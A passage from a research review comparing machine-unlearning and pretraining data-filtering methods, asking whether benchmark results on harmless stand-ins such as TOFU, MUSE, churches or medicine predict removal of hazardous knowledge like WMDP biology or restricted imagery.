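ESD left the most sexual content of these six methods but was nearly the best on violence. AdaVD removed almost all the sexual content but left more shocking content than any other method. The ESD and RECE figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of this. Still, the pattern suggests that results on nudity, the restricted content researchers test most, do not reliably predict results even on other restricted content. TRCE and the prototype method did well in all three categories, so a method that does well in several categories may be more likely to work on an untested one.

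### Damage to the rest of the model

Tests that erase everyday objects can also mislead about how much erasure damages a generator's other pictures. FID, a common measure of general picture quality, compares the statistics of a model's pictures with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. In Infinity, ESD-x raised FID from 25.3 to 52.2 when it erased nudity, but FID was 23.1 when it erased churches. Part of its success on nudity therefore came from spoiling the pictures, and Yang and colleagues show examples in which it blurs the whole image. The church test did not reveal this damage, probably because ESD-x had hardly erased the churches.

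In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the harmless stand-in was usually a better guide to how much erasure damaged the model's other images. *AEGIS* reports FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, for ten methods after erasing each concept. The original model scored 16.7. For nine methods, the score after erasing nudity was within 3 points of the score after erasing churches. The exception was SalUn, which scored 17.4 for churches and 33.6 for nudity. Another method, ED, also did little damage when erasing churches, with an FID of 17.5, but the researchers left it out of the nudity comparison because it did too much damage.

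FID covers pictures of all kinds, so it can miss damage to concepts close to the target, much as the MMLU average did not show the loss of virology in language models. Fuchi and Takagi found that 10 of their 11 methods scored nearly the same on general quality measures. The eleventh, SDD, scored well on direct erasure but badly damaged unrelated pictures.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to test whether erasing one concept from an image generator damages related ones. It has more than 100 concepts, grouped by how the erased concept relates to the others. Related concepts may look similar (cats and tigers), be artists with similar styles, belong to the same larger category (goldfish and guppies) or form a familiar pair (the sun and the moon). After each erasure, the researchers use a model that matches pictures with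 words to check whether the generator can still draw the erased concept, its synonyms and the related concepts.

Methods that erased more of the target usually did more damage to similar concepts. After UCE, the checker still recognised the erased object in 42% of pictures, but recognition of similar-looking objects fell only from 85% to 83%. After Receler, it recognised the erased object in 8% of pictures and similar objects in 65%. Recognition of similar artists fell further, from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler. A test that erased a single object would therefore have been a poor guide to Receler's effect on styles.

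When Amara and colleagues added concepts similar to the erased one to the retain set, the generator drew those concepts better, but the erased concept gradually returned. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, did not prevent the damage to similar concepts. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to protect general biology knowledge with research papers close to their forget set.

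EraseBench also includes explicit concepts, a category that covers sexual content, culturally sensitive themes and other safety-related material. This allows another comparison between ordinary and restricted targets. The overall score is a harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-e} + \dfrac{1}{100-g} + \dfrac{1}{s}}$$

where $e$ is the percentage of pictures in which the checker still recognises the erased concept, $g$ is the same for its synonyms, and $s$ is the same for its neighbours. The score is low if any one of the three parts goes badly. In each cell below, the first number is the general benchmark score and the second is the score for explicit concepts. AdvUnlearn is a method that trains the model against difficult prompts.

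| Method | Similar-looking objects | Same larger category | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 49 / 63 | 51 / 63 | 78 / 76 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70 / 68 | 72 / 58 | 74 / 71 |
| Receler | 78 / 68 | 60 / 56 | 75 / 75 |

In the first and last columns, the three methods rank in the same order on the general benchmark and on explicit concepts. In the middle column, UCE moves from last on the general benchmark to first on explicit concepts. On similar-looking objects, Receler leads UCE by 28 points on the general benchmark but by only 5 on explicit concepts, so the general score predicts the right winner and greatly overstates its lead.

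Among the image studies, this is the most favourable evidence that rankings transfer, but it covers only three methods. Amara and colleagues included explicit concepts under each type of relation, so the general scores may contain some of the same results as the explicit-concept scores, which would inflate the agreement between them. The overall score also combines removal with damage, so two methods can reach the same total in opposite ways.

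The neighbours of nudity include medical illustration, classical art and ordinary pictures of people. Objects and artists have no neighbours much like these, so a test on churches can't measure how much erasing nudity damages them. Yang and colleagues' NudeNet counts give some idea of that damage. They counted sensitive body parts and also ordinary ones such as feet, which a good method should leave alone. ESD-x reduced the ordinary parts from 529 to 176, while SACE left 375 and removed slightly more of the sensitive parts.

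### Imagery that researchers cannot test

Adult nudity is itself a stand-in for worse imagery, especially child sexual abuse material, which researchers can't lawfully use in tests. No public evidence shows whether unlearning results on adult nudity predict results on that illegal material.

One good reason to expect some transfer is that a generator unable to draw any nudity would also be unable to draw much of the illegal material, just as a weapon with a missing component doesn't work. But this argument relies on complete removal, and even the most effective method in Yang and colleagues' human test left nudity in 7% of pictures and heavily damaged the rest. The argument is little help in predicting which illegal images a partly erased model could still produce.

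A more selective method, which removed only illegal content and left nudity in art and medicine alone, would be even harder to judge. The standard nudity test would count everything this method was designed to preserve as a failure, and would rank it below a method that blurred every human body.

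## Whether the best method on one stand-in is the best on another

A stand-in that wrongly predicts how much a model forgets could still be useful if it ranks methods correctly. Nobody appears to have published a ranking of many methods on hazardous material, so the nearest evidence is whether harmless stand-ins rank methods the same way. In image generators, tests on objects and on nudity mostly disagreed. In language models, the agreement ranges from good to none, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how teams tune and score the methods.

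Most papers test a method on only one kind of benchmark, so their results can't show whether the best method on one is also the best on another. Fan and colleagues list the benchmarks that earlier papers used for twelve unlearning methods, and only SimNPO appears under both TOFU and WMDP.

### What agreement between stand-ins can show

Disagreement between stand-ins tells us more than agreement does. Suppose that two stand-ins each have a rank correlation of $r$ with the hazardous target. Their correlation with each other must then be at least

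$$2r^2 - 1$$

which is 0.62 when $r$ is 0.9. If two stand-ins put the methods in unrelated orders, they can't both have a correlation above about 0.7 with the target, and anyone who relies on one of them needs a reason for preferring it.

Two harmless benchmarks could rank unlearning methods identically and both give the wrong ranking for hazardous biology, for instance because both test isolated facts. Agreement is more reassuring when the benchmarks differ from each other in the ways that harmless and hazardous material differ, such as how entangled the material is with other knowledge and at what point in training the model learned it.

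### One set of methods on four benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran the same methods on TOFU and three other benchmarks. MUSE tests whether a model can still recite the benchmark's news articles or Harry Potter chapters and answer questions about them. RWKU has about 13,000 questions on its 200 famous people. Hubble is a set of models with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on text that included the forget set, along with a version trained without it. Hubble's facts are useful because the experimenter knows their source, as with TOFU, and the model learned them in pretraining, as with RWKU.

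In each cell below, the first number is how much of the forget set remains and the second is how much wanted knowledge or ability remains, both out of 100. CEU is a baseline from a shared library of unlearning code, and SHRED is the researchers' own method.

| Method | TOFU | MUSE, Harry Potter | RWKU | Hubble, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18 / 45 | 3 / 20 | 8 / 25 | 39 / 50 |
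| Gradient difference | 0 / 63 | 22 / 37 | 9 / 28 | 99 / 50 |
| NPO | 29 / 56 | 25 / 45 | 51 / 61 | 96 / 50 |
| SimNPO | 66 / 61 | 30 / 51 | 55 / 61 | 84 / 50 |
| RMU | 82 / 61 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 47 | 85 / 51 |
| CEU | 0 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 58 | 43 / 50 |
| SHRED | 6 / 64 | 24 / 52 | 28 / 57 | 11 / 51 |

Before unlearning, the first number was 59 for Harry Potter, 80 for RWKU and 100 for Hubble. NPO lowered the RWKU score by about 30 points with little harm to the model, but it had almost no effect on Hubble's facts. Gradient difference removed all the TOFU knowledge without harming the model's other abilities, but almost none of Hubble's. Plain gradient ascent ruined the models on Harry Potter and RWKU but was the best of the older methods on Hubble.

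SimNPO came close to the ideal score on Harry Potter, which is the 29 that a model retrained without the chapters gets, but Hu and colleagues report that it failed on MUSE's news articles. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*. SimNPO lowered the score on questions about the articles only from 64 to about 60, while a model retrained without them scored 33.

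When the six older methods are ranked by forgetting alone, their rankings correlate at 0.66 between TOFU and RWKU, 0.20 between TOFU and Harry Potter, and -0.09 between TOFU and Hubble. By the rule above, the TOFU and Hubble rankings can't both correlate above about 0.68 with the ranking of these six methods on any hazardous target. These figures are rough, because each score is one point on a trade-off between forgetting and damage, and a ruined model is counted as having forgotten the material.

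Hubble also has a test on passages from books, but it can hardly distinguish better unlearning methods from worse ones. The model scores 19.7 before unlearning and a model trained without the passages scores 16.9, so a perfect method could lower the score by only 2.8 points.

Hu and colleagues conclude that SHRED alone does well on every benchmark. SHRED is their own method, so they had an interest in that result and may have tuned SHRED more carefully than its rivals. On RWKU, CEU caused slightly more forgetting than SHRED and also preserved more general ability. SHRED's results are still the most consistent in the table, but even SHRED had only a small effect on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A method can therefore do well on four stand-ins and still do poorly on the one closest to hazardous knowledge.

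### Nine methods on real concepts

Chew and colleagues ranked nine methods on the real concepts in their benchmark, GEMMU. A method's score was the model's average result on concepts to keep minus its average on concepts to forget. They tuned each method's settings separately and tested with pictures and question wordings not used in training.

| Method | Rank on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rank on Qwen3-VL-8B |
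|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (GADiff) | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal training | 2 | 3 |
| KL Min | 3 | 7 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 1 |
| RMU | 5 | 4 |
| MANU | 6 | 5 |
| LLMU | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 8 |
| NPO | 9 | 9 |

Chew and colleagues name GADiff and SCRUB as the two strongest methods and note that both are among the oldest and simplest. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to diverge from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and to match them on the retain set. There is good evidence for ranking GADiff in the top two, but refusal training has the same average rank as SCRUB. On LLaVA, the methods in second, third and fourth place are within about 3 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

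The newer method MANU, which removes the parts of a network most active on the forget set, beat GADiff on an earlier benchmark of invented people. But on GEMMU with LLaVA, GADiff scores 61 and MANU scores 4. The reversal may be due to the earlier benchmark's use of invented facts, or to tuning, since that benchmark used the same settings for every method.

The ranking of methods changes with the model, even on the same benchmark. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.75, so we shouldn't expect two different stand-ins to agree much better than that. The ranking also depends on the type of question. If we count only LLaVA's answers to text-only questions, which are closer to tests of hazardous knowledge, KL Min rises to second and RMU falls to last.

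### How shared settings create or hide a ranking

KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. Chew and colleagues compared it with RMU on LLaVA at two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. If two papers had each tested both methods at only one of these rates, they would have reached opposite conclusions about which method was better.

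The reason is that the methods work at different learning rates. In the separate searches on LLaVA, gradient ascent did best at 0.000001 and refusal training at 0.0002, 200 times higher. Refusal training would probably have no effect at a rate low enough for gradient ascent, and gradient ascent would probably destroy the model at a rate high enough for refusal training. On Qwen's fruit questions, refusal training barely changed accuracy at the three lowest of the four rates tried and worked only at the highest.

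A shared setting can also hide a real difference between methods. They all tie if the rate is too low for any of them to cause forgetting, or so high that every model collapses. Many of the settings that Chew and colleagues tried damaged the retained concepts about as much as the targets. Comparing methods only at those settings would suggest that none is selective.

Searching separately for each method helps, but the search has to be wide enough. On Qwen, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have been better. One of these, KL Min, came seventh, possibly because its search stopped at 0.00002, below the rate at which it did best on LLaVA.

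### The same methods on TOFU and WMDP

*UnlearningSoup* reports results for seven methods on both invented authors and WMDP. The methods are gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, three other variants of gradient ascent (WGA, SatImp and BS-T), and LUNAR, which steers the model towards refusals. The paper is mainly about merging unlearned models, but the comparison here uses the results without merging.

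The TOFU score combines forgetting and retention on a scale from 0 to 10, and was measured after unlearning 20 authors from Llama-3.1-8B. The WMDP results come from Zephyr-7B, with accuracy averaged over the biology and cybersecurity questions. The WMDP score is MMLU accuracy minus WMDP accuracy, so it also combines forgetting and retention. The last column is the squared difference between a method's two ranks.

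| Method | TOFU score | TOFU rank | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | MMLU minus WMDP | WMDP rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 8.058 | 1 | 26.6% | 52.6% | 26.0 | 1 | 0 |
| LUNAR | 7.259 | 2 | 27.0% | 50.2% | 23.2 | 4 | 4 |
| SimNPO | 7.115 | 3 | 29.0% | 50.5% | 21.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| WGA | 7.114 | 4 | 27.7% | 51.0% | 23.3 | 3 | 1 |
| SatImp | 6.868 | 5 | 27.6% | 51.5% | 23.9 | 2 | 9 |
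| NPO | 6.621 | 6 | 28.6% | 50.1% | 21.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 6.230 | 7 | 27.0% | 44.4% | 17.4 | 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20.5. For $n$ methods, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20.5}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.63$$

This is moderate agreement, but with only seven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. SimNPO beats WGA on TOFU by 0.001, and swapping their ranks on TOFU would raise the correlation to 0.72.

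The agreement also comes entirely from the top-ranked and bottom-ranked methods. BS-T is first on both benchmarks and gradient difference is last on both. Among the other five methods, the correlation is about -0.05. A developer could have used TOFU to find the best method and avoid the worst, but not to choose among the rest.

Ranking the methods by WMDP accuracy alone gives a correlation with TOFU of only 0.31, mostly because gradient difference, which makes the model forget well but damages it the most, moves up from last to joint second. The accuracies also range only from 26.6% to 29.0%, each with a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points. Because every method brings the model close to chance level, WMDP accuracy is little help in identifying the best one.

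For the same seven methods, the MUSE ranking is closer to the WMDP ranking than the TOFU ranking is. When each method is scored by its retained knowledge minus the forget-set material it still remembers, the ranking on MUSE's Harry Potter text has a correlation of 0.88 with the WMDP ranking, and the first four places are identical. On MUSE's news articles, the correlation is 0.76. One possible reason is that the methods train on passages of text in both MUSE and WMDP, but on question-answer pairs in TOFU. Seven methods are too few to establish that MUSE predicts WMDP results better than TOFU does, but it would be worth checking with more.

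All these correlations would probably be lower with a wider range of methods. Most of the seven are closely related, and they don't include RMU, whose results vary the most between benchmarks.

### Invented authors and real people

Zare Zade and colleagues ran six older methods on TOFU and on a set of real people whose details the model had memorized well in pretraining. ME trains the model to give every possible word equal probability, and IDK-AP trains it to refuse, with an added loss that protects normal answers. Each score is the average of forgetting and retained ability, out of 100.

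| Method | 2 invented authors | 10 invented authors | 20 invented authors | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK-AP | 68.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| NPO | 67.6 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 46.4 |
| ME | 73.8 | 72.6 | 59.7 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 64.0 | 35.1 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Gradient difference | 68.0 | 16.6 | 25.2 | 43.7 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.77, which is the best evidence here that a ranking of methods on implanted facts can hold for pretrained ones. The ranking was much more stable than the scores. For example, NPO stayed in the top half, but its average fell by 18 points, mainly because it did far more damage to knowledge about similar real people. The two tests also used different models (Llama-2-7B for the invented authors and Llama-3-8B for the real people), so the agreement isn't limited to one model.

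The size of the forget set can affect how methods rank as much as its content does. Gradient difference ranked second of the six methods when the model had to forget 2 authors, and last when it had to forget 10. A developer who wanted to remove a large subject would learn little from a ranking based on 2 authors.

### Why the orders differ

Rankings probably differ between benchmarks partly because some test whether a method can remove a list of facts and others test whether it can remove a field. RMU removed the least of any method in Hu and colleagues' TOFU test, yet it is among the strongest methods on WMDP. In TOFU, the text to forget and the text to keep are both short biographies of invented authors, so it is hard to scramble activations on one without damaging the other. The difference between hazardous biology and ordinary Wikipedia articles is much clearer. This would also explain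 why RMU easily beats SCRUB on WMDP but ranks below it on GEMMU, where the forget and retain sets are also the same kind of text.

Some researchers change their method when they move from unlearning particular facts to unlearning whole fields. For TOFU, Zare Zade and colleagues train the model to imitate the outputs of a copy of itself whose attention is less focused. For WMDP, they train it to match the copy's internal activations instead. The WMDP version came close to RMU, lowering Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy to 32.1%, but that result can't be credited to the version that did well on TOFU.

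WMDP's forget texts also don't cover everything its cybersecurity questions test, which puts any method that removes only what the texts contain at a disadvantage. TOFU doesn't have this problem because its forget set includes every tested fact.

Teams get different results even when they test the same method on the same benchmark, so tuning may matter as much as the choice of benchmark. On MUSE's Harry Potter questions, NPO's forget-set score was 2 in Fan and colleagues' test, 25 in Hu and colleagues' and 37 in Zare Zade and colleagues'. On the material to be retained, RMU scored 60 in Fan and colleagues' test but 0 in Hu and colleagues'. The teams didn't all use exactly the same measure, but that can't account for a difference between 60 and 0. *UnlearningSoup* also found that settings that work well for one model or dataset often fail on another, which is why its seven methods needed further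 tuning on WMDP.

The choice of score can move a method from first place to last. Gradient difference has the lowest, and so best, forget-set score in Hu and colleagues' TOFU results because its probability of giving the right answer is zero. In the example they print, the model repeats one fragment about 60 times. The same method gets 0.01 out of 100 for removing 20 authors on Zare Zade and colleagues' forgetting score, which includes a measure of how varied the model's words are. Fan and colleagues judge RMU the best of their twelve methods overall on WMDP, but models gave fewer correct written answers after unlearning with seven of the others.

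Which method is best also depends on the aim of unlearning. On Harry Potter, Fan and colleagues' NPO model scores 2 on the forget set and their RMU model scores 24. NPO would be better for removing hazardous knowledge, where a lower score is always better. For a copyright or privacy request, the ideal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. In Zare Zade and colleagues' tests, a model retrained without the chapters scores about 30, so RMU is closer to that ideal.

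### Methods meant for only one task

Hu and colleagues explain their weak WMDP result by saying that they designed SHRED to remove the contents of particular documents, not a whole domain, so they leave WMDP out of their main comparison. Fan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They chose WMDP to study the removal of a capability, and regard TOFU and MUSE as tests of removing particular data.

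This is a reasonable defence of the methods. A person who wants a company to delete their records doesn't need a method that also works on virology, and a method that disrupts a whole field would be a poor choice for that request. But the defence also makes TOFU harder to use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. If TOFU and WMDP set different tasks, a high rank on TOFU is little help in choosing a method for dangerous biology, and a developer would need a ranking on harmless fields that the model learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues ran the right kind of test when they removed law and economics, but only with CUT and its successor, RMU.

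## Models trained from scratch without the material

Removing law from a finished model is a closer test of removing dangerous biology than removing invented authors is, but it has no reference model for comparison. Nobody knows how Zephyr would have answered questions on law and jurisprudence if its training data had never included law. Researchers can get such a reference by training a new model from scratch on data that leaves a subject out. Its scores show how low scores on that subject should fall after unlearning, and how much nearby knowledge is missing because the text was absent.

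According to Rando and colleagues, if the unlearned model has an ability that the reference model lacks, the removed text still has some influence. If the reference model has the ability too, they say unlearning shouldn't suppress it. The second rule suits privacy better than safety, since a developer would want a dangerous ability gone even if the model could have picked it up from harmless text. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns against treating a reference model as a perfect standard, because the remaining data may contain related information and another training recipe might give a different reference.

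With one exception, what researchers left out in the studies below was again a stand-in.

### Leaving out proxy biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion mixed web text with extra science and examples of instructions and questions. They stopped there because the unfiltered model had by then scored above 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. The models differ only in their data, so the filtered ones are a good reference for measuring what the unfiltered model learned from the removed text.

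The "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was identical in the first stage, but in the second a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The team also tried the classifier in the first stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

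The table shows results on the two repaired versions of the WMDP biology test and on general knowledge. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter, first stage | Filter, second stage | 868 harder-to-guess questions | 1,076 questions, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
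| Keywords (strong) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords (weak) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

General ability held up under every filter. All four filtered models were close to chance when the tester scored each answer separately. They scored about 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, so even a model that has read little of the material may score well above chance on such questions.

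The results are less informative about nearby biology. The team checked high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. CUT damaged virology performance most, so the study can't show how much of that damage would result just from training a model without the papers.

The filter also had an advantage that a filter for dangerous knowledge might lack. O'Brien and colleagues took its keywords from papers in WMDP's forget set, which was the source of some of the test questions, and trained its classifier partly on that set. To filter hazardous biology equally well, a developer would need a similar collection of hazardous papers.

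### Whether the removal lasts

Filtering and circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, gave similar scores on the proxy questions, but circuit breaking lost its effect far sooner during further training on related biology papers. Over 10,000 steps of this training, the filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but a model treated with circuit breaking did badly. A model can read about a subject it has never studied, so circuit breaking seems to have impaired more than the model's knowledge of the subject. Two models can therefore get the same score on a stand-in but differ in what they have lost and in how durable the removal is.

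O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant but not immune to further training, and they concede that 10,000 steps is a modest amount in absolute terms. They expect the supply of good text to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to restore the knowledge. WMDP was expensive to make, and dangerous papers would be harder to collect than the harmless ones in its forget set. If they are right, the experiment understates how durable the removal of hazardous knowledge would be. But they add that nobody understands well how the difficulty of collecting such text relates to its effect on a model.

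### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to prevent every kind of harmful behaviour. They tested two models from another project, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtering made that model only slightly more resistant to harmful further training, and more vulnerable to some harmful prompts.

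Their explanation is that scientific and engineering facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never read those documents can't supply the facts. A model needs no particular fact to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. They therefore expect filtering to work against dangerous knowledge but not against toxicity or a willingness to help with harm. The evidence is one pair of small models and similar findings by other teams. If the distinction is right, experiments on toxic language are a poor guide to removing dangerous scientific knowledge.

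O'Brien and colleagues list several other limits. Their models handle only text and have no chatbot training. The team used WMDP as the boundary of acceptable biology instead of trying to set one themselves. Discarding so many documents may have changed the models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

### Leaving out all of biology

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used all of biology as a much broader stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label the text.

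Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps the biology articles in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for them. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. For a sample of articles known to be about something else, the researchers switch off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

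The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The measure was loss, or how badly the model predicts text, on articles it hadn't seen. A good method raises the loss on biology and keeps it low elsewhere.

At any given loss on culture, geography and history, SGTM had the highest loss on biology, followed by the strict filter and then the weak one. At any given loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, SGTM was still highest, but the weak filter came second because the strict filter had removed those subjects from the training data. Which filter is better therefore depends on which knowledge one wants to keep. SGTM needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

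The strict filter removed more biology than the weak one partly because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. Even a subject with a ready-made label overlaps with others. The weak filter removed no articles labelled as neighbouring subjects, but it still raised the loss on those subjects above that of the unfiltered model. Even perfect removal can therefore be expected to weaken some nearby knowledge, so an unlearning method that weakens it a little hasn't necessarily failed.

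The durability results agree with those of O'Brien and colleagues. During retraining on biology, SGTM's effect lasted about seven times as long as RMU's and about as long as the strict filter's.

Shilov and colleagues found some evidence that SGTM works better in larger models, but they tested this on an even easier stand-in. They trained models with 8 to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving some of it unlabelled. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model learned only as much from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would from 0.5% to 2% of it, while smaller models learned more. Dangerous biology would probably be harder to separate from harmless biology, because papers on both use most of the same words, whereas Spanish looks very different from English.

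The researchers call their results a proof of concept. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones and too weak for WMDP scores to mean much, and biology probably makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous text does of real training data. They also caution that a higher loss may not mean worse performance on actual tasks and doesn't prove that a dangerous capability is gone.

### Medicine as the target

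Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as their stand-in and biology as the related subject to preserve. They say they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, so a web page could lose a sentence about drug doses and keep the rest.

Token filtering and document filtering both had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with the best form of token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and no lower than it on more distant subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*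 (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size on the removed abilities and stayed small on the others.

A small experiment may therefore underestimate how much filtering would remove from a large model. But Shilov and colleagues worry that large models might need more accurate filters. They cite research on deliberately corrupted training data in which a roughly constant number of bad documents was enough to influence a model of any size. A filter that misses the same share of documents lets more of them through when the collection is larger. Medicine is a poor subject for testing this because a few missed pages hardly matter in so large a field, but they could matter a great deal for a dangerous finding that appears in only a handful of papers.

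In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) kept medicine as the stand-in and added active suppression. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. They then trained the model on the rest, adding one step of gradient ascent every 50 steps on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The next table gives results for their largest model, which has about 1 billion weights. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on correct exam answers was than in an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much further medical training the model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering.

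| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 1.5 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 20.4 |

RMU removed the most medical knowledge, but its effect was much less durable than DETER's. A developer releasing a model's weights could therefore choose the wrong method even if tests on a stand-in correctly showed which one removes the most. DETER also damaged biology knowledge about half as much as RMU did. It was 3 times as durable as document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as durable in the largest, but this trend is approximate because the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest.

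The effect of filtering lasted much longer in some studies than in others. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after training on less than a thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. The models differ in size, but the tests probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can improve at that by picking up their style. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, where style helps less. Without a common test, nobody can apply either study's durability figure to hazardous biology. Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish that the trends extend to truly hazardous capabilities, other fields or larger models.

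### From a whole field to its dangerous part

Medicine and biology make convenient stand-ins because they are large. Even a small model learns enough medicine for researchers to notice when it is gone, and nobody has to decide which parts of the subject to spare. Hazardous biology is a small part of a useful field, so the boundary runs through subjects such as virology. Researchers disagree about where virology belongs; Li and colleagues meant to preserve it, while Rathi and Radford included it in the medicine they wanted to remove. The exact boundary matters little when the target is all of medicine, but it matters far more when the target is dangerous virology.

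A broad stand-in can exaggerate how much leaving material out harms a model's other abilities. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from image generators. It treated 131 ImageNet classes of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 classes as "unsafe". A generator trained only on the safe pictures almost never drew the unsafe objects, but its pictures of dogs were worse than those of a generator trained on everything, with an FID of 10.7 against 7.9 (lower is better). The unsafe pictures had apparently taught the full model something about light and composition. Truly restricted content would be a much smaller share of the data, so leaving it out should do less harm.

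A broad stand-in may also make removal look more thorough and durable than it would be for a narrow target. A model that lacks only the dangerous part of biology still has the background knowledge, so it might work out some of what is missing, or relearn it faster, than a model trained without any biology could. None of these experiments tested this directly. O'Brien and colleagues came closest, since their models kept ordinary biology and the removal still lasted, but their keyword filter also took out a great deal of harmless science. The model they trained with their most permissive filter would be a better test of narrow removal, but they don't report its scores.

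Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the exception, because it tested leaving out text about actual weapons. The researchers used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the company's training data, then trained models with and without it. Removing it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance, with no significant loss on ordinary science, general knowledge or code.

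This experiment removed real dangerous material and tested the model on a stand-in, the reverse of the usual design. We can't tell from a 3-point drop how much weapons knowledge the filtering removed. The model could have lost most of that knowledge and still answered many WMDP questions using ordinary biology, or it could have lost little of either. The unfiltered model scored only 9 points above chance, which left little room for a larger drop. Chen, Tucker and colleagues didn't test durability.

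While building the filter, the team found that results on artificial documents did not carry over to real training data. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they asked a language model to write some, using WMDP questions for the harmful ones and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. A large model following written instructions classified these documents best. But when the team added it as a second step to their filter for real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than a model trained with no filtering at all. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two-step filter isn't quite the same as the classifier that did best on the artificial documents. Still, the team dropped the second step and used a smaller classifier that had come second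 on those documents.
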